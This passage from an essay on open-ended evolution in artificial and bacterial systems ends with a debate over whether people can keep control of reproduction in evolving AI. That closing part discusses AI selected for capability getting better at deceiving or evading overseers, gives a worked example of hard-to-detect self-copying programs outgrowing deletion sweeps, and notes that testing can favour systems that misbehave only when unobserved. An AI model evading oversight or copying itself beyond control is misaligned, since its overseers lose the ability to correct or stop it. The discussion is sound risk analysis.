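In both groups, the programs copied themselves and the list of rewards was fixed. The groups differed only in whether the designer rewarded intermediate steps. The results show that self-reproduction alone didn't lead to EQU in the time available, and that a fixed, designer-specified rule can produce a complex feature if it also rewards simpler ones. They don't show that such a rule can keep evolution going, because the list ended at nine functions.

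Taylor and colleagues report preliminary results in which fitness rose without levelling off in Avida's standard environment. They also cite work in which coevolution led to more complex programs, which suggests that changing opponents can add to the complexity that a designer's fixed rewards produce.

Hiroki Sayama's Hash Chemistry more directly challenges the view that endogenous fitness is necessary. It scores particles with a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a number. The formula never changes, but it can score groups of neighbouring particles as well as single ones. Groups can keep growing, so the set of things that might score well is enormous. Packard and colleagues consider this a mechanism for open-endedness, even though the fitness is extrinsic.

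Hash Chemistry shows that a fixed scoring rule doesn't have to confine evolution to a small space. However, the scores are arbitrary, so a high-scoring group doesn't necessarily do anything its parts couldn't do. Someone who wants new abilities, and not just new combinations, could reasonably be unimpressed.

### Bacteria in a constant environment

In 1988 Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from nearly identical cells. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each culture to a fresh flask with the same limited supply of sugar. They don't score the cells or choose which ones to move, and the cells copy themselves. The researchers also freeze samples so that they can grow later generations in the same flask as the ancestor. They measure fitness as the evolved cells' growth rate relative to the ancestor's.

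If constant conditions have a best possible solution, fitness should level off. One curve that does so is a hyperbola, where *t* is the number of generations and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to the data:

*w*(*t*) = 1 + *at* / (*t* + *b*)

As *t* grows, fitness gets closer and closer to 1 + *a* but never exceeds it. A power law also slows down but has no ceiling:

*w*(*t*) = (1 + *bt*)<sup>*a*</sup>

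The hyperbola and the power law are hard to tell apart over a short period. This illustration uses invented constants, with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 5,000 for the hyperbola and *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.005 for the power law.

| Generations | Fitness on the hyperbola | Fitness on the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.53 | 1.48 |
| 50,000 | 1.73 | 1.74 |
| 500,000 | 1.79 | 2.19 |
| 5,000,000 | 1.80 | 2.75 |

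Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared the two curves in 2013, using 50,000 generations of data. The power law fitted better. It also did better at predicting later fitness from the early part of the record, which is stronger evidence, because a flexible curve can fit past data without capturing the trend. No one can observe the absence of a ceiling, of course, and a curve that fits 50,000 generations may fail over five million. (By the strict rule that Bedau and colleagues used for their activity statistics, even this power law would count as bounded, since it grows more slowly than time.)

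Fitness can rise without anything new evolving, for example if cells just get faster at eating the same sugar. But one population also evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical in the medium that its ancestor couldn't use when oxygen was present. The researchers had put the citrate in the flask themselves, though they didn't intend it as food.

The researchers keep the medium constant, but the bacteria change the conditions for one another. This complicates what the experiment once seemed to show, that self-reproducing organisms can keep adapting while the conditions for success stay the same. In several populations, a type's success depends on how common it is, and in one well-studied case some cells feed on what others release. In 2017, Benjamin Good, Michael McDonald and colleagues reported, from DNA samples covering 60,000 generations, that separate lineages had come to coexist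 for long periods in most of the twelve populations.

The bacterial experiment doesn't separate self-reproduction from a changing criterion, because the bacteria have both and there is no comparison group in which someone else does the copying. Ray's programs also copied themselves without a score, but under steady pressure to be short, they soon reached a minimum length and stopped. The bacteria have kept improving under steady pressure to grow fast. Their reproduction is no more endogenous than the programs', but they have real chemistry to work with and about 4.6 million letters of DNA, compared with 80 instructions in Ray's ancestor program.

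At the York workshop, Nathaniel Virgo proposed that open-endedness depends on the range of possible organisms and how they relate to fitness. If that range contains an enormous number of different solutions, and small changes lead from one to another, evolution might continue without coevolution or a changing environment. The bacterial results are compatible with this but can't confirm it, because the bacteria interact and so could be coevolving.

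### Novelty without adaptation

Evolution can also keep producing new forms without selection. The neutral shadow, a control without selection, does this whenever its mutations create genotypes that haven't existed before. Bedau and colleagues found that Echo's shadow often contained more genotypes than Echo, because natural selection eliminates badly adapted types. The shadow would therefore often score higher than Echo if open-endedness were measured by the number of different forms.

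Complexity can grow without selection too. Suppose a gene with two functions is accidentally duplicated, and each copy then loses a different function. The organism now needs both genes to do what one did before. It is more complicated but no better adapted, and it can't easily go back. If life starts near the simplest form that can work, even random increases and decreases in complexity will make the most complex organism in a population more complex over time. Channon notes that biologists still disagree about how much natural selection contributed to the complexity of life on Earth. Standish writes in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* that most people equate open-ended evolution with growing complexity, although the two seem to be different.

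Packard and colleagues accept that open-endedness can occur in systems that seem free of adaptation and selection, and they give novelty search as an example. Novelty search has no pressure to adapt to an environment, but it does select for difference, so purely random variation is a better example.

Packard and colleagues describe a very simple system by Arend Hintze that keeps producing new entities. These are statistically much the same as the old ones, and Packard and colleagues treat the system's diversity as trivial. The usual way to exclude trivial novelties is to require that novelties be adaptive. This brings fitness into the definition of open-ended evolution, but it doesn't require that fitness to be endogenous.

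### No artificial system has general acceptance

Recent work hasn't produced an artificial system that researchers widely accept as open-ended. In 2025, López-Díaz and colleagues reported that researchers still didn't fully agree on the definition of open-endedness, including whether it requires that complexity be able to grow.

de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, write that no artificial life system seems to have matched the biosphere, and that only a few programs, such as Geb, have shown signs of open-endedness. They tested the Tree of Life Simulation, in which agents move around a grid, eat one another and produce clones when they have enough energy. Genes determine traits such as speed, lifespan and which prey an agent can detect. Nobody scores the agents, so fitness is endogenous, although the program does the copying.

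They ran it 20 times for two million steps each and applied Channon's tests:

| Test | Result over 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Total activity keeps growing | Yes in 8 runs, no in 4, unclear in 8 |
| Total and median activity keep growing after comparison with the shadow | No in all 20 |
| New adaptive activity stays positive | No in all 20, and mostly zero |

The first row is weak evidence, because a fixed set of genes that never disappears can make total activity grow. The other two rows suggest that selection wasn't continually establishing new genes.

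However, De Pinho and Sinapayen's definition of a gene may be a problem, because they treated each value of a trait, such as a speed of 3, as a separate gene. A value can vanish from the real population, survive in the shadow, and later reappear in the real population with a negative score. This may help explain why the totals fell below zero. They suggest repeating the analysis with individuals or species as the components, and replacing their by-eye judgment of the curves with a more systematic method.

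### How the definition changes the verdict

The systems combine the disputed features in different ways:

| System | What makes the copies | What decides success | Evidence of continuing novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | The program, once an agent has enough resources | Resources, fights and trade | Adaptive activity stayed bounded |
| Geb | The program, when an agent mates | Killing and mating | Passed the revised activity test in 15 of 20 runs |
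| Tree of Life Simulation | The program, once an agent has enough energy | Eating and avoiding being eaten | Failed the revised test in all 20 runs |
| Avida in 2003 | The organisms | Copying speed, plus the designer's rewards | EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but the list of functions was fixed |
| Bacteria | The organisms | Growth in the flask, including effects on one another | Fitness still rising after 50,000 generations, with one striking new ability |

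If any endless supply of different forms counts as open-ended evolution, then random variation is enough and endogenous fitness is unnecessary. Few people who claim that endogenous fitness is necessary would care about this objection.

If the novelty has to be adaptive, Geb is the strongest artificial case. Accepting it means giving up the claim that organisms must copy themselves, since Geb's program copies them. Geb is still consistent with the weaker claim that no designer may score the organisms. Refuting that claim would require a system in which a designer scores the organisms to pass a comparable test. Hash Chemistry and the systems that reward novelty are candidates, but their results are not yet conclusive because they use different measures of success.

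A stricter definition requires evolution to keep producing new kinds of organism and new levels of organisation, as it has on Earth. No artificial system meets this definition, so life on Earth is the only example. It has endogenous fitness and self-reproduction, but also chemistry, a huge environment and four billion years, and a single example can't show which of these were necessary. The claim that open-ended evolution requires endogenous fitness is easiest to defend under this definition, partly because there is so little evidence to test it against.

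### Varying one feature at a time

Most of these comparisons are between whole systems that differ in dozens of ways. A better experiment would change one feature at a time in a single world. Taylor's distinction between evaluation and reproduction provides a basis for this.

The world could contain programs that copy themselves and compete for energy. The experimenter would then have three switches:

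| Feature | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Each program runs its own copying routine | The simulator makes the copy when the routine would have finished, with the same rate of errors |
| Selection | A program reproduces when it has enough energy | The simulator ranks programs by energy and decides how many offspring each gets |
| Competitors | Programs meet their living neighbours | Programs meet recorded neighbours from the start of the run |

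The three switches give eight versions of the world. All should start from the same population and have the same average birth rate, or one version might do better just by going through more generations. Each would need its own regularly reset shadow and measures of novelty and complexity. Repeating the runs in larger worlds would show whether a plateau came from the rules or from a lack of room.

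If Ray was right, evolution should stall whenever the simulator does the copying. If continued evolution depends mainly on changing competition, as Taylor's account suggests, the versions with recorded neighbours should stall whatever does the copying. Soros and Stanley would expect the ranked versions to do worse than the versions with an energy threshold, because ranking would remove potential ancestors of later discoveries.

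Moving copying from the programs to the simulator would also remove the copying routines that parasites like Tierra's exploit. To change only what makes the copies, the experimenter could leave those routines in the programs and let neighbouring programs use them to obtain energy, while the simulator produced the offspring.

If a version whose organisms were both copied and ranked from outside kept producing adaptive novelty for as long as the others, that would be strong evidence that open-ended evolution doesn't require endogenous fitness. If only the self-copying versions kept producing novelty, the requirement would hold for that world. Someone would then have to repeat the comparison in a world made of different materials, because the bacteria and Ray's programs suggest that the materials matter a lot.

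## Whether the sources of novelty also produce selfish replicators

A selfish replicator is a variant that spreads at the expense of other individuals, either by taking what they make or use, or by skipping work that the population or its designer depends on. The term implies no motive, and selfishness is a matter of degree, since every successful variant in a crowded world displaces others to some extent. Tierra's parasites were clearly selfish, but they also kept the communities around them more varied. If the features that sustain novelty always produce selfish variants, then anyone who breeds bacteria or AI systems for novelty will get them, even without releasing anything into an open ecosystem.

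### Parasites that made their hosts more complex

In the 2003 Avida experiment, the hardest of nine logic functions, EQU, evolved only when the designers also rewarded easier ones. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) tested whether parasites could replace those rewards.

Their hosts were self-copying programs that obtained resources by performing any of the nine functions, and harder functions brought no extra resources. Performing a function also exposed a host to infection, because a parasite could infect any host that shared at least one of its functions. The parasite then took 80 per cent of the host's processing time and used it to copy itself. Each run began with one host that could perform only NOT, one of the two easiest functions. The researchers added 400 parasites with the same ability in 50 runs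 and none in 50 others.

They measured a host's complexity by how many times its hardest function requires Avida's one logic instruction, from once for NOT to five times for EQU. They also ran several variations to find out what the parasites contributed:

| Treatment | Complexity the hosts reached |
|---|---|
| Parasites evolve alongside hosts | Highest, with EQU in 17 of 50 populations |
| No parasites | Lowest, with EQU in none of 50 |
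| Researchers remove the parasites halfway through | Between the two |
| Parasite types stay fixed at the mix from halfway through an earlier run | Between the two |
| Parasite types change as they did in an earlier run, whatever the present hosts do | Between the two |
| Researchers alternately pick one resistant host and one parasite that can infect it | About the same as with no parasites |

Zaman and colleagues attribute the extra complexity to parasites accumulating functions. Harder functions gave hosts no special protection, so an arms race does not explain it. A host performing EQU was just as exposed to a parasite that performed EQU as a host performing NOT was to one that performed NOT. The two populations could have cycled between a couple of easy functions forever. But many parasites could perform four or five functions, while most hosts performed only one, so a host that went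 back to an old function was still exposed. It could escape only by performing a function the parasites had not yet met, and the untried functions were mostly harder. The last treatment in the table supports this explanation. It kept only one parasite at a time, so there was no varied population to make old functions dangerous, and the extra complexity disappeared.

Parasites also changed how readily hosts could evolve. Single mutations that switched a host from one function to another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites.

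This is strong evidence that selfish replicators can be a source of novelty. It is weaker evidence that sources of novelty produce selfish replicators, because the researchers introduced the parasites themselves. The hosts also had only nine functions to discover. In the 2003 experiment, rewards for easier functions had produced EQU at least as often without parasites, although the designers had to decide in advance which intermediate functions to reward.

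### Replicators from random code

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, put no organisms into their world, selfish or otherwise. They filled a "primordial soup" with random strings of 64 bytes, usually 131,072 of them, and treated each string as a program in a very small programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. The simulation then repeats these steps:

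1. It pairs the programs at random and joins each pair end to end.
2. It runs the joined string as a single program for a limited number of steps. The instructions can copy bytes from one place to another, so a program may rewrite itself or its partner.
3. It splits the string into two programs again and returns both to the soup.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran each of four versions of their simulation 1,000 times. The simulation pairs programs in rounds called epochs. It has no fitness function and no built-in step that copies programs. But if a program happens to copy itself over its partner, the population gains a copy of that program and loses the partner.

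| Version | Length in epochs | Runs in which replicators took over |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a low rate of random mutation | 16,000 | 40% |
| No mutation, and a fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |
| Standard, stopped early | 128 | 0.3% |
| Stopped early, with one hand-written replicator added at the start | 128 | 22% |

The short runs suggest that the random starting strings seldom included a replicator that could take over. Even the hand-written one usually failed, since a partner's code can destroy a lone replicator before it spreads. Replicators also arose in other languages, including the instruction set of the Z80, a real processor. They never arose from random code in SUBLEQ, a language with one instruction, although hand-written replicators spread once the researchers added them. The shortest one they could write was 60 bytes long, and they suspect that a replicator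 of that length is very unlikely to appear by chance. Whether replicators arise without a fitness function therefore depends partly on the language.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, a follow-up from the same Google team, cast doubt on this. The earlier team had detected replicators only once they dominated the soup. Knierim and colleagues instead tested individual programs, running each one against random partners and checking whether this produced working copies. The interacting soup produced its first replicator after about five million tested programs. Strings drawn uniformly at random took about 29 million, but random strings with a better-chosen mixture of bytes took only about 94,000. Interaction was therefore not an especially good way to find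 replicators, but it was necessary for their spread. When Knierim and colleagues blocked the more complex kinds of copying between programs, replicators still appeared but did not take over.

Random variation can thus produce a selfish replicator without any help from interaction, while interaction determines whether it matters to anyone else.

Replicators in these soups were selfish from the start, because every copy erased another program. They also reduced variety at first, as a few strings replaced many others. New forms followed, and in the Z80 version several kinds of replicator coexisted until a sturdier kind displaced them. But Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call their evidence for growing complexity anecdotal, so the experiments are much better evidence of how replicators begin than of whether they keep producing novelty.

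Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, divided 524,288 random 32-byte Z80 programs among 32 niches and assigned each niche a polynomial to calculate. A program that gave the right answer for three sample inputs was more likely to interact with another program, but it still had to copy itself. The first successful replicators filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions. As they spread, they displaced programs that could do the calculations, and the number of solved tasks fell.

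Later replicators used an instruction that copies a whole block of memory at once. Copying took only a few bytes, which left room in the program for a calculation. Once these replicators took over, the number of solved tasks rose above its earlier level. They would eventually have taken over without the tasks, because mutation was less likely to break them, but the tasks made this happen much faster. In this soup, selfish replication first destroyed useful abilities, then spread them once it took a more compact form.

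### How copying errors produce parasites

Parasites that nobody introduced appear in laboratory chemistry as well as in soups and simulations. *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* (Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi, 2022) describes an experiment with RNA, a molecule that can carry genes as DNA does. The starting RNA contained the gene for an enzyme that copies RNA. The researchers supplied the machinery for making the enzyme from the gene, and enclosed everything in tiny droplets of water in oil. Every five hours, for 240 rounds, they diluted the droplets with fresh ones and shook the mixture so that the droplets merged and divided.

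Copying errors produced new hosts as well as parasites that had lost part of the enzyme's gene and relied on enzymes from other RNAs. At first, different lineages rose and fell in turn. By the end, three host lineages and two parasite lineages had coexisted for about 50 rounds. One host's enzyme could copy all five lineages. One parasite depended on that host, while the other could use the enzymes of all three hosts. Two further runs, both started from an early stage of the first, also ended with several hosts and parasites coexisting.

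*Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity* (Kamiura, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi, 2022) describes a theory in which these networks grow as a parasite appears, then a host that resists it, then another parasite, and so on. The laboratory results fit this theory reasonably well. But because the parasites arose spontaneously from the hosts, the results don't show how far the hosts would have diversified without them.

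Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017), in *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*, argue that this outcome is unavoidable. Their reasoning is a thought experiment about any replicator that encodes its own copying machinery:

1. The replicator must contain instructions for the machinery, and also a signal by which the machinery recognises what to copy.
2. An error can delete some of the instructions and leave the signal intact.
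3. The shortened version still gets copied by machinery that others provide, and it copies faster because it is shorter.
4. The machinery could prevent this by checking the whole sequence before copying it. That check has a cost, and while there are no parasites it has no benefit, so replicators with a less thorough check outcompete those with a complete one.
5. Parasites can then invade.

If everything mixes freely, the parasites may multiply until no hosts remain to make the machinery, and the system collapses. Dividing the population into compartments or regions can prevent this, as the droplets did for the RNA.

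The argument is convincing for the systems it describes, but two of its steps depend on organisms doing the copying. When a designer's program makes the copies, organisms carry no copying instructions for a mutant to drop. The designer also supplies the resources for any check, so evolution can't remove the check to save them, although the designer might.

### The five features compared

The features that people have proposed as sources of novelty differ in how closely they tie it to selfish replication:

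| Feature | Evidence as a source of novelty | Evidence as a source of selfish replication |
|---|---|---|
| Heritable variation | One RNA lineage became five through copying errors | The same kinds of error produced the RNA parasites |
| Self-reproduction | Made Tierra's parasites possible, and gave the Z80 programs more varied routes to solutions | Replicators in random code erased their partners, and the first ones displaced programs that solved tasks |
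| Interaction among organisms | Parasites led Avida's hosts to harder functions, and creatures in Chromaria gave one another places to settle | Avida's parasites lived on their hosts' processing time, and replicators in the soups needed interaction to spread |
| A minimal criterion | Kept creatures in Chromaria behaving in useful ways, but created no opportunities by itself | Removes selfish variants that fail it, and does nothing about those that pass |
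| Access to outside resources | One bacterial population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which the researchers had not intended as food | Mostly indirect: a new resource need not come from neighbours, but it can free a variant from limits on its growth |

Heritable variation is the only feature that every designer must include, because nothing evolves without it. It allows selfish variants to arise in any evolving system, but whether they spread depends on the system's other features.

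Of the sources of novelty, interaction between organisms is the most closely linked to selfishness, but even that link is loose. An Avida parasite takes most of its host's resources, while a creature in Chromaria that settles on another's body takes nothing the other still needs, yet both gave other organisms something new to adapt to.

Outside resources could weaken the connection further. The bacteria that fed on citrate could use food that their neighbours could not, so they could multiply without taking their neighbours' sugar. Such resources carry a different risk, because many artificial worlds limit a population by rationing the energy or processing time that the designer supplies, and a variant with its own supply would escape the ration. The experiments on replicators and parasites described here all used closed systems or supplies that the researchers controlled, so they don't test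 how serious this risk would be.

### When the designer makes every copy

Self-reproduction is the easiest feature for a designer to remove. In Chromaria, organisms can create opportunities for one another even though a program makes every copy. It is uncertain how long Chromaria's novelty lasts. Cicala and colleagues tested the removal of self-reproduction in one version of their soup, where the simulation copied the first program of each pair exactly over the second. They kept everything else the same, including the niches and the tasks.

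Populations solved more of the harder tasks when copying was built in. Programs did not have to reserve space for copying instructions, and mutations could not damage their ability to reproduce. But these populations reached their solutions by fewer routes. Each niche occasionally received programs from other niches, so a solution to an easy polynomial could become the starting point for a harder one. The programs that solved a given task usually came through the same earlier niche across runs with built-in copying, while the earlier niche varied more when programs copied themselves. This difference remained when the researchers raised the mutation rate in the version with built-in copying, so extra errors don't seem to fully explain it.

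The result partly supports both sides. Self-reproduction added variety to the evolutionary process, as Ray would have expected, but it didn't add to what the population achieved, and it caused useful programs to be lost early. Neither version could be open-ended, because the designer had fixed the list of polynomials.

Built-in copying ruled out parasites like Tierra's, but it left plenty of competition, since each copy still erased a neighbour.

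The treatments with fixed and replayed parasites in Avida separate the two in another way. Whenever a parasite reproduced, the program discarded the offspring's inherited code and gave it a type from a stored list. The parasites could still multiply and harm their hosts, but they couldn't adapt to them. Hosts evolved more complexity than they did without parasites, but less than they did with parasites that were free to evolve. Part of the benefit therefore remained when the researchers controlled the parasites' heredity. In the replayed treatment, hosts may have evolved less complexity partly because they wiped out the parasites in 30 runs, compared with 12 when both evolved freely. Extinction can't explain much of the shortfall with fixed parasites, which died out in only three of 49 runs.

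But the stored lists came from earlier runs in which parasites had evolved freely. The experiment shows that people can reuse the products of free coevolution under tighter control, not that they could have written an equally good list themselves.

### How strong a check has to be

Even when the designer makes every copy, a variant may spread by skipping its work. In an example with invented numbers, each member of a population performs a useful task. A mutant that starts as 1 per cent of the population skips the task and, with the time it saves, gets copied 1.1 times as fast as the others.

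The ratio of mutants to ordinary individuals starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. The mutants make up half the population when the ratio reaches 1, which takes *t* generations, where 1.1<sup>*t*</sup> = 99. Solving for *t* gives about 48.2, so the mutants pass the halfway point in generation 49.

Now suppose the designer tests every offspring and removes those that fail. All ordinary offspring pass, and so does a proportion *c* of the mutant's. The ratio then changes by a factor of 1.1*c* per generation, so the mutant spreads only if *c* is above 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent.

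| Mutant offspring that pass | Growth of the ratio per generation | Mutant's share after 100 generations | Generations to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no check) | 1.1 | 99% | 49 |
| 95% | 1.045 | 45% | 105 |
| 91% | 1.001 | 1.1% | 4,598 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.4% | Never |
| 50% | 0.55 | Practically zero | Never |

The check can miss nine out of ten mutants here and still make them decline, because their advantage is small. A variant that copies *r* times as fast spreads only if more than 1/*r* of its offspring pass the check. One that copied twice as fast would spread unless the check removed at least half of its offspring.

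A check that wrongly removes ordinary individuals has to catch more mutants. If 95 per cent of ordinary offspring passed, the mutant could spread if its pass rate exceeded about 86 per cent. A stricter check may also reduce novelty, since a useful new form can fail a test designed without it in mind. In Chromaria, the strictest criterion left the world nearly unchanged. Populations under repeated testing can also evolve responses to the test, so a pass rate measured at the start may not last.

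The arithmetic also assumes that ordinary individuals reproduce reliably, which was not true in the early soup of Cicala and colleagues. With their usual settings, a program that failed its task got 30 to 43 per cent as many chances to start an interaction as one that passed. By the rule above, a failing program would have needed to copy itself more than twice as effectively as a passing one to spread. Replicators that solved nothing spread anyway, because most of the programs that solved tasks couldn't copy themselves.

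Sometimes the structure of a population limits the spread of selfish replicators. *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells* describes a model of simple cells containing separate genes, some of which are parasites that do nothing for the cell but get copied 50 per cent faster than the others. In the hardest test, parasites made up a quarter of all genes at the start. By the arithmetic above, they would reach half in three rounds of copying in a single well-mixed population. In the model, they began to decline in the second generation of cells and had almost disappeared by about the sixteenth. They declined because some daughter cells receive fewer parasites by chance when a cell divides, and those cells do better. This process doesn't need a designer to identify the parasites, but it does require genes to share the fate of the cell they are in.

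### Selection without reproduction

If selfish replicators need copying, strict limits on copying should stop them. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) argue in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* that natural selection can occur without reproduction. They define reproduction as multiplication in which parents have a special influence on the traits of particular offspring. The usual conditions for natural selection require heredity, which depends on that influence. Papale and colleagues replace heredity with "memory", a degree of stability over time in the mix of types in a population. Both heredity and lasting changes to the environment can produce this stability.

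Their model contains two types of unit, A and B, which cannot copy themselves. The environment produces both at random. Units can alter the environment so that it later produces more of their own type, much as a beaver's dam benefits beavers that are not yet born. At regular intervals every unit is destroyed, but the alterations remain.

In the first simulations, the environment initially produced B twice as fast as A. When only A could alter the environment and resources were unlimited, A made up 83 per cent of the population after two of these extinctions. A later simulation used a grid of 100 small environments, only one of which produced A at first. B also lasted twice as long as A. At each extinction, a unit had a 1 per cent chance of moving to a neighbouring environment instead of disappearing. After 35 extinctions, A had almost completely replaced B. But in a single environment where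 both types could make alterations and A was only twice as good at it, B's greater durability kept the two at similar numbers.

No A has an identifiable parent, but one could object that this is still indirect reproduction, since the presence of A's leads to more A's. Whether to call the process natural selection is partly a question of definition, and the answer doesn't change its practical meaning. In the versions with limited resources, A spread at B's expense without any A copying itself.

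The model has two fixed types and no mutation, so it covers only changes in how common those types are and doesn't show that novelty can continue in this way. Papale and colleagues say that explaining new traits would require populations that regenerate and accumulate variation. For now, there is better evidence that selfish spread can occur without reproduction than that open-ended evolution can.

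Banning self-copying is therefore not enough to prevent selection if something else keeps making new individuals and what it makes depends on the effects of earlier ones. The designer's own program could do this if it chose which types to produce by consulting records that the individuals can alter. Types that alter the records in their own favour would become more common, even though the program makes every copy. Deleting the whole population would not reset the process, just as the extinctions in the model did not. The designer would also have to restore the records.

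## Whether people can keep control of reproduction in evolving AI

Researchers could switch off the computers that held Avida's parasites and the replicators in digital soups. AI systems are harder to keep in one place because companies and users all over the world copy, modify and replace them. In 2026, a group of biologists and AI researchers debated a philosopher in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) about whether this copying and modification could turn into evolution that nobody can stop. Both sides think uncontrolled natural selection among AI systems would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and whether breeding AI systems for ability brings it closer.

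### Hendrycks and the comparison with dogs

The debate started when the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development meets the usual conditions for natural selection, because there are many AI systems, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as when organisms help relatives or can expect help in return. Hendrycks thinks those circumstances are unlikely to hold for AI systems far more capable than people, so the most selfish and power-seeking systems would outcompete the others.

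Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), reply that these conditions are only a minimum. Following Godfrey-Smith, they hold that evolution can be Darwinian to different degrees. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit from a few parents, change comes in small steps, and nobody plans it. AI developers, by contrast, borrow from competitors, redesign whole systems at once and can partly predict what a change will do. They consider this foresight the most important difference and compare AI development to the domestication of animals.

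Human Progress' essay *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* defines domestication by who controls reproduction. Dogs are domesticated because people decide which ones breed, and breeders have mostly excluded dogs that attack people. Animals that escape and breed on their own are feral. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most roam unsupervised. On this view, intense competition between AI companies needn't produce aggressive AI, because customers may prefer obedient products.

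The comparison with dogs is more convincing than the claim that AI evolution is less Darwinian. Bacteria also take genes from other lineages, which helps them acquire resistance to antibiotics, so a population can be much less Darwinian and still be very hard to control. But control over reproduction gives people a way to end a lineage they don't like.

### The argument that breeders will lose control

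Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry answered in April 2026 with a PNAS paper, *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Their argument that the first could turn into the second goes roughly as follows:

1. Evolution needs only information that something copies, varies and selects. AI systems that people reuse, adjust and recombine may soon qualify.
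2. Farmers kept control of crops and livestock because the traits they wanted, such as more milk or larger fruit, don't help an organism escape.
3. AI developers want greater cognitive ability. A more capable system is better at deceiving or evading its overseers, so developers are selecting for a trait that weakens their own control.
4. Unless control is perfect, it favours the variants that get around it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.
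5. Among variants that reproduce outside human control, selection favours whatever spreads, including cheating and parasitism. Tierra is their main digital example.
6. Such systems would use resources that people need. They could do great harm without being cleverer than people or intending any harm.

The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports two biological analogies from the paper for the last step. The rabies virus, which has no intelligence, changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria made much of the planet hostile to earlier life when they began to photosynthesise. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that physical robots could be dangerous with only an animal's intelligence, especially if they cooperated as ants do.

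In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry disputes the third step by pointing out that programmers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades without making them any harder to control. This shows that ability in general doesn't bring a drive to dominate. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an AI agent that writes and runs software has many of the skills it would need to evade a check or copy itself. Whether selection for ability weakens control therefore depends on which ability people select for.

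Boudry also thinks a desire for self-preservation would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. That may be true, but a variant can spread at others' expense without any desires, as the first parasites in Tierra did after a single mutation.

### How imperfect control selects for escape

In an invented example of the fourth step, a million self-copying programs are loose on a network, and 100 of them are hard to detect. Every week, defenders delete 99 per cent of the ordinary programs and half of the hard-to-detect ones. The survivors then multiply tenfold before the next sweep.

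| Weeks | Ordinary programs | Hard-to-detect programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,900 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 99,990 | 500 | 100,490 |
| 2 | 9,999 | 2,500 | 12,499 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 12,500 | 13,500 |
| 4 | 100 | 62,500 | 62,600 |
| 6 | 1 | 1,562,500 | 1,562,501 |

The defenders seem to be winning for the first two weeks. By the sixth week, there are more programs than at the start, and nearly all of them are hard to detect.

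Müller and his co-authors conclude that only perfect control would avoid this problem, and HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports their recommendation that human control over AI reproduction be "absolute and complete". Mathematically, slightly less than perfect control can be enough. If programs multiply *m*-fold between sweeps, a variant declines whenever each sweep deletes more than 1 − 1/*m* of its copies. In the example, *m* is 10, so deleting 91 per cent of the hard-to-detect programs would have been enough. If the programs only doubled each week, the defenders would need to delete just over half.

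Staying above this threshold is difficult because defenders have to do it for every variant that appears, including ones nobody has seen yet. Slowing reproduction makes this easier for all variants at once, which is a good reason to focus on copying instead of relying on better detection. If a designer's program makes every copy, the designer can stop the copying.

Selection for escape can also happen while people control all the copying. If developers discard every system that misbehaves during testing, the systems they keep will include any that misbehave only at other times. Farmers have selected weeds in a similar way without meaning to. They pulled up the ones they could recognise, and over many generations some weeds came to look like the crop.

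### Many breeders

Müller and his co-authors object that Boudry and Friederich assume someone is in charge of which models spread. They think the situation looks more like ecology than animal breeding, because users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Some companies publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model does, and anyone can then copy and modify the model. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then favour whatever keeps people's attention, and criminals may favour skill at hacking.

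Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from the often unconscious choices of thousands of people, with no central programme. Different people also want different things, so they are less likely to push all AI systems towards a single selfish type. If a criminal breeds an AI system for fraud, the harm comes from the criminal's intentions, just as the harm from cigarettes comes from the companies that designed them to be addictive.

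Boudry is right that having many selectors doesn't make selection blind. But he addresses who chooses, and control also depends on whether anyone can reverse the choice. A village could stop sowing a bad variety of wheat, but no company can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it, even if each of them had sensible reasons for copying it.

Unconscious selection also weakens the contrast with ecosystems. When people copy the program they find most likeable, they select for whatever makes it likeable, which could include flattery or false claims about itself. Boudry thinks it is misleading to call such traits selfish, just as it would be odd to say poodles' genes manipulate people into liking fluffy dogs. But if a trait spreads because it affects the judgement of the people choosing, those people no longer fully control the criterion, and this can happen long before any program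 reproduces by itself.

### Rare failures and precaution

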